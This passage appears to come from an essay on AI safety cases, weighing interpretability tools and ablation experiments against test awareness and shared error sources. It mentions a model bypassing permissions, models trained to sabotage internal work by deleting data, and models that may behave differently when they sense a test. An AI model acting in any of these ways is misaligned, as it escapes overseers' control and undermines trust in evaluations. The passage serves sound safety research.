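Developers also use tools that read a model's activations without changing them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tools help explain behavior. Its automated system, CHIVE, searches transcripts for unexpected behavior, then has an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs. When a Gemma model made a coding error, for example, the agent proposed that misleading parameter names had caused it, which predicts that renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

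Karvonen and colleagues then gave other agents a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five queries to a sparse autoencoder or to one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never described whether one caused the other.

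This is only indirect evidence about knockouts, because the agents could read activations but not ablate anything. If anything, it favors intervention. A system card may report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", but Karvonen and colleagues note that this reassures readers only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive until someone checks them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also acknowledge that the behaviors in their test were mostly simpler than those in system cards.

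The transcript-only baseline would also be a good addition to knockout studies. Before concluding that an ablation revealed why a model behaved as it did, a developer should check how much an evaluator could have learned by reading the transcript or editing the prompt. To study test awareness, for example, an evaluator could make the scenario look more realistic instead of steering the model. Rewriting the scenario can accidentally change how tempting the misbehavior is, and steering can accidentally change the model's values. If both methods produced the same rise in misbehavior, neither side effect would be a likely explanation.

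### One support among several

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such evidence could fit in a complete argument. It uses four narrower claims to support the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The four concern earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. A suppression experiment would bear mainly on the alignment assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

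In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

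The review indicates that developers relied mostly on something close to an inability argument in 2026, though it doesn't settle whether any particular ablation was sound. That argument will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will have to depend more on the kinds of evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

A knockout experiment can still be useful if it fails for different reasons than the rest of the evidence. Suppose a safety case rests on three pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each one's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, the figure is at least 5%. Test awareness could be such a cause. An ablation study that uses the same staged scenarios and grader as the behavioral tests will share many of their errors, even if its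 method looks different.

Samuel Bowman, who worked on Anthropic's first assessment of this kind, found independence hard to achieve. The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophe. The traditional plan was to rest such a case on limited capability, alignment and control. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reports that this approach is inadequate for today's models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence.

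Developers could measure how often knockout evidence misleads them. Anthropic has tested its alignment audit in a similar way. It trained three models to sabotage its internal work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, then had to predict which models were trained to sabotage. Flipping a coin for each model would give a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

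To test knockout evidence, one team could train some models in which a harmful behavior has a single route and others in which it also has a backup that works only in certain situations. A second team, not told which were which, would ablate the components it found responsible for the behavior and decide whether each model was now safe. The share of models with a hidden backup that it wrongly declared safe would estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which researchers otherwise have to guess.
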